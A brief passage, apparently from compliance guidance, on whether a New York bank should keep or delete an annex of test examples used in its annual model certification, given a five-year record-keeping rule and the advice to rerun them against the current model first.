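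Keeping the annex is risky, but deleting it too soon may break a record-keeping rule. A New York bank that relies on the test for its annual certification may have to keep the supporting data for five years. Before archiving the examples, the bank should run them against the current model and treat any that still get past it as an open weakness.
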